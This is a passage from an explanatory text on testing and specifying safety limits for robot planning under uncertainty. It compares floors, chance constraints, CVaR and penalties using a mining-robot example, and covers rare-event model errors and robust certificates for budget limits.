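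Rare disasters make both estimates unreliable. A tester who watches the delivery company's accident-prone policy for 400 trips has a 96% chance of seeing no accident and reporting an average damage of zero. Assuming a maximum damage per accident lets the tester set upper limits on both averages. After 3,000 trips without an accident, the accident rate is probably below 0.1%. If no accident can cost more than 10,000 euros, the average damage is then below 10 euros per trip, and the average over the worst 1% of trips is below 1,000 euros. Without a known maximum, no number of accident-free trips puts an upper limit on the average, since an accident that has not yet happened could cost any amount.

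A single bad run can disprove a floor, but testing cannot prove one, because any finite series of good runs could miss a rare violation. For example, 3,000 tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing the one-in-a-million sensor error that invalidates the mining robot's guarantee. Testing can at most show that violations are rare, which is the evidence for a chance constraint. A floor needs a proof, and the proof applies to the model. Rossi and colleagues see proofs and tests as complementary, because a proof covers a wide range of conditions while a test examines particular ones in detail.

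Limits that apply throughout execution require much more testing. If a robot reaches a narrow passage in one run out of 100, it takes about 300,000 ordinary runs to observe it there 3,000 times. The tester can save time by starting runs at the passage, but only after recreating what the robot would believe when it got there. Belief thresholds need a different check, which compares the robot's beliefs with the truth. When the robot assigns a 5% probability to a collision, there should be a collision about 5% of the time.

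A penalty does not specify an acceptable failure rate, so testers have no limit to check the robot against. They can measure how often it fails, but someone must still decide whether that rate is acceptable. The measured rate can also depend on how failure is defined. Knox and colleagues note that California requires developers to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the safety driver takes over or the system switches off. A cautious driver who takes over often shortens this distance but may also prevent collisions.

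Choosing a policy by its test results makes those results too optimistic. Suppose a designer has 20 policies that all fail in 2% of runs, tests each one 100 times, and accepts any that fails at most once. Each policy has a 40% chance of passing, so at least one will almost certainly pass and appear to meet a 1% limit. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again with new runs.

### Changing one probability

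The same kind of optimism affects planning with an inaccurate model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world models that errors can accumulate over a sequence of predictions, and that a planner can favour actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. Lauri and colleagues say that in robotics, either an expert writes the planning model beforehand or an algorithm learns it from data, and that both methods leave errors.

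Suppose the mining robot plans with a 0.9 probability of type 1 ore when the true probability is 0.8, but the possible events are the same. The table, calculated from the example of Chatterjee and colleagues, shows which policy the planner chooses and the outcome. Policy A mines for type 1 at once, B makes one safe attempt first, C mines safely until it succeeds, and D makes two safe attempts before sensing.

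| Requirement | Policy chosen | Result the planner expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 for a wreck | A | penalised value of 40, 10% wrecks | penalised value of 30, 20% wrecks |
| Entropic risk, coefficient 0.08 | B | score of 28.8 | score of 25.1 |
| CVaR over the worst 30% | A | score of 33.3 | score of 16.7 |
| Return of at least 5 | D | never below 6.25, mean of 37 | the same |
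| At most 5% wrecks, deterministic policy | B | 4% wrecks | 8% wrecks |
| At most 5% wrecks, lots allowed | coin toss between A and C | 5% wrecks | 10% wrecks |

Only the floor still holds, because a worst case does not depend on probabilities. D would keep its guarantee even if type 1 ore were the rare kind. Policy C's zero probability of a wreck is equally secure.

CVaR protects only the mean against wrong probabilities. Under the original model, A's CVaR, its average over the worst half of outcomes, is 40. This equals A's mean when the probability of type 1 ore is 0.8. But at that probability the CVaR itself falls to 30, so a requirement on CVaR has no such margin for error.

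An outcome missing from the model has the opposite effect. If every safe attempt carries a 0.1% chance of breaking the drill for good and the model omits this, D no longer guarantees anything, because the robot may end up with a return of 0. B's probability of a wreck rises only from 4% to about 4.1%, still within the 5% limit. A floor therefore works better when the designer can list everything that might happen but does not know the odds, as with a lock that has a few known failure modes. A probability limit works better when the odds are well known from experience but the list may be missing a few rare causes.

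Very strict probability limits depend on the model's probabilities for rare events, which are the hardest part to get right. Cheng and colleagues tested common ways of modelling other drivers on recordings from German motorways. The tests favoured the models, because every test drive had close matches in the training data, the models were given the lane the driver was heading for, and the predictions had to hold for only two seconds. A normal distribution was reasonable for probabilities of 1% and above, but highly inaccurate below that. The probabilities for rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and Cheng and colleagues found that more data would not solve the problem. A safety margin wide enough to cover one-in-ten-million movements extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for another car to drive alongside.

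### Allowing for error in advance

A designer can require the limit to hold for every model that fits the data. Suppose the 0.9 probability of type 1 ore comes from 100 earlier deposits, of which 10 were type 2. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of type 2 runs from about 5% to 18%. At 18%, B wrecks the robot in 7% of runs and breaks the 5% limit. Making two safe attempts and then mining for type 1 wrecks it in 2.9% of runs, so a cautious planner would choose that policy. It would still meet the limit if the true probability of type 2 were 20%. If the original estimate is right, choosing this policy over B reduces the mean return from 39 to 37.8.

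Lu and Yi build this kind of caution into their 2026 certificates for budget limits, and also allow for outcomes that have never appeared in the data. For each state and action, they accept every set of probabilities whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is at most

$$\kappa_n = \frac{(d_0 - 1)\log(n+1) + \log(|S|\,|A|/\zeta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples for that state and action, $d_0$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, and $\zeta$ controls the chance that the true probabilities fall outside the accepted range somewhere in the model. An outcome that has not occurred in $n$ samples may have a probability of up to $1 - e^{-\kappa_n}$. With two possible next states, 100 combinations of state and action, a $\zeta$ of 5% and 3,000 samples of each combination, this limit is 0.52%. That is about five times what the simple test allows after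 3,000 failure-free runs, partly because the certificate has to cover all 100 combinations.

If no policy passes, Lu and Yi's algorithm reports the problem as unresolved instead of relaxing the limit. This is inconvenient, but it shows that the designer needs to collect more data or reconsider the limit. The method still requires the designer to know $d_0$ and to include every relevant state. It can allow for a broken drill that has never appeared in the samples, but only if the model has a state for it.
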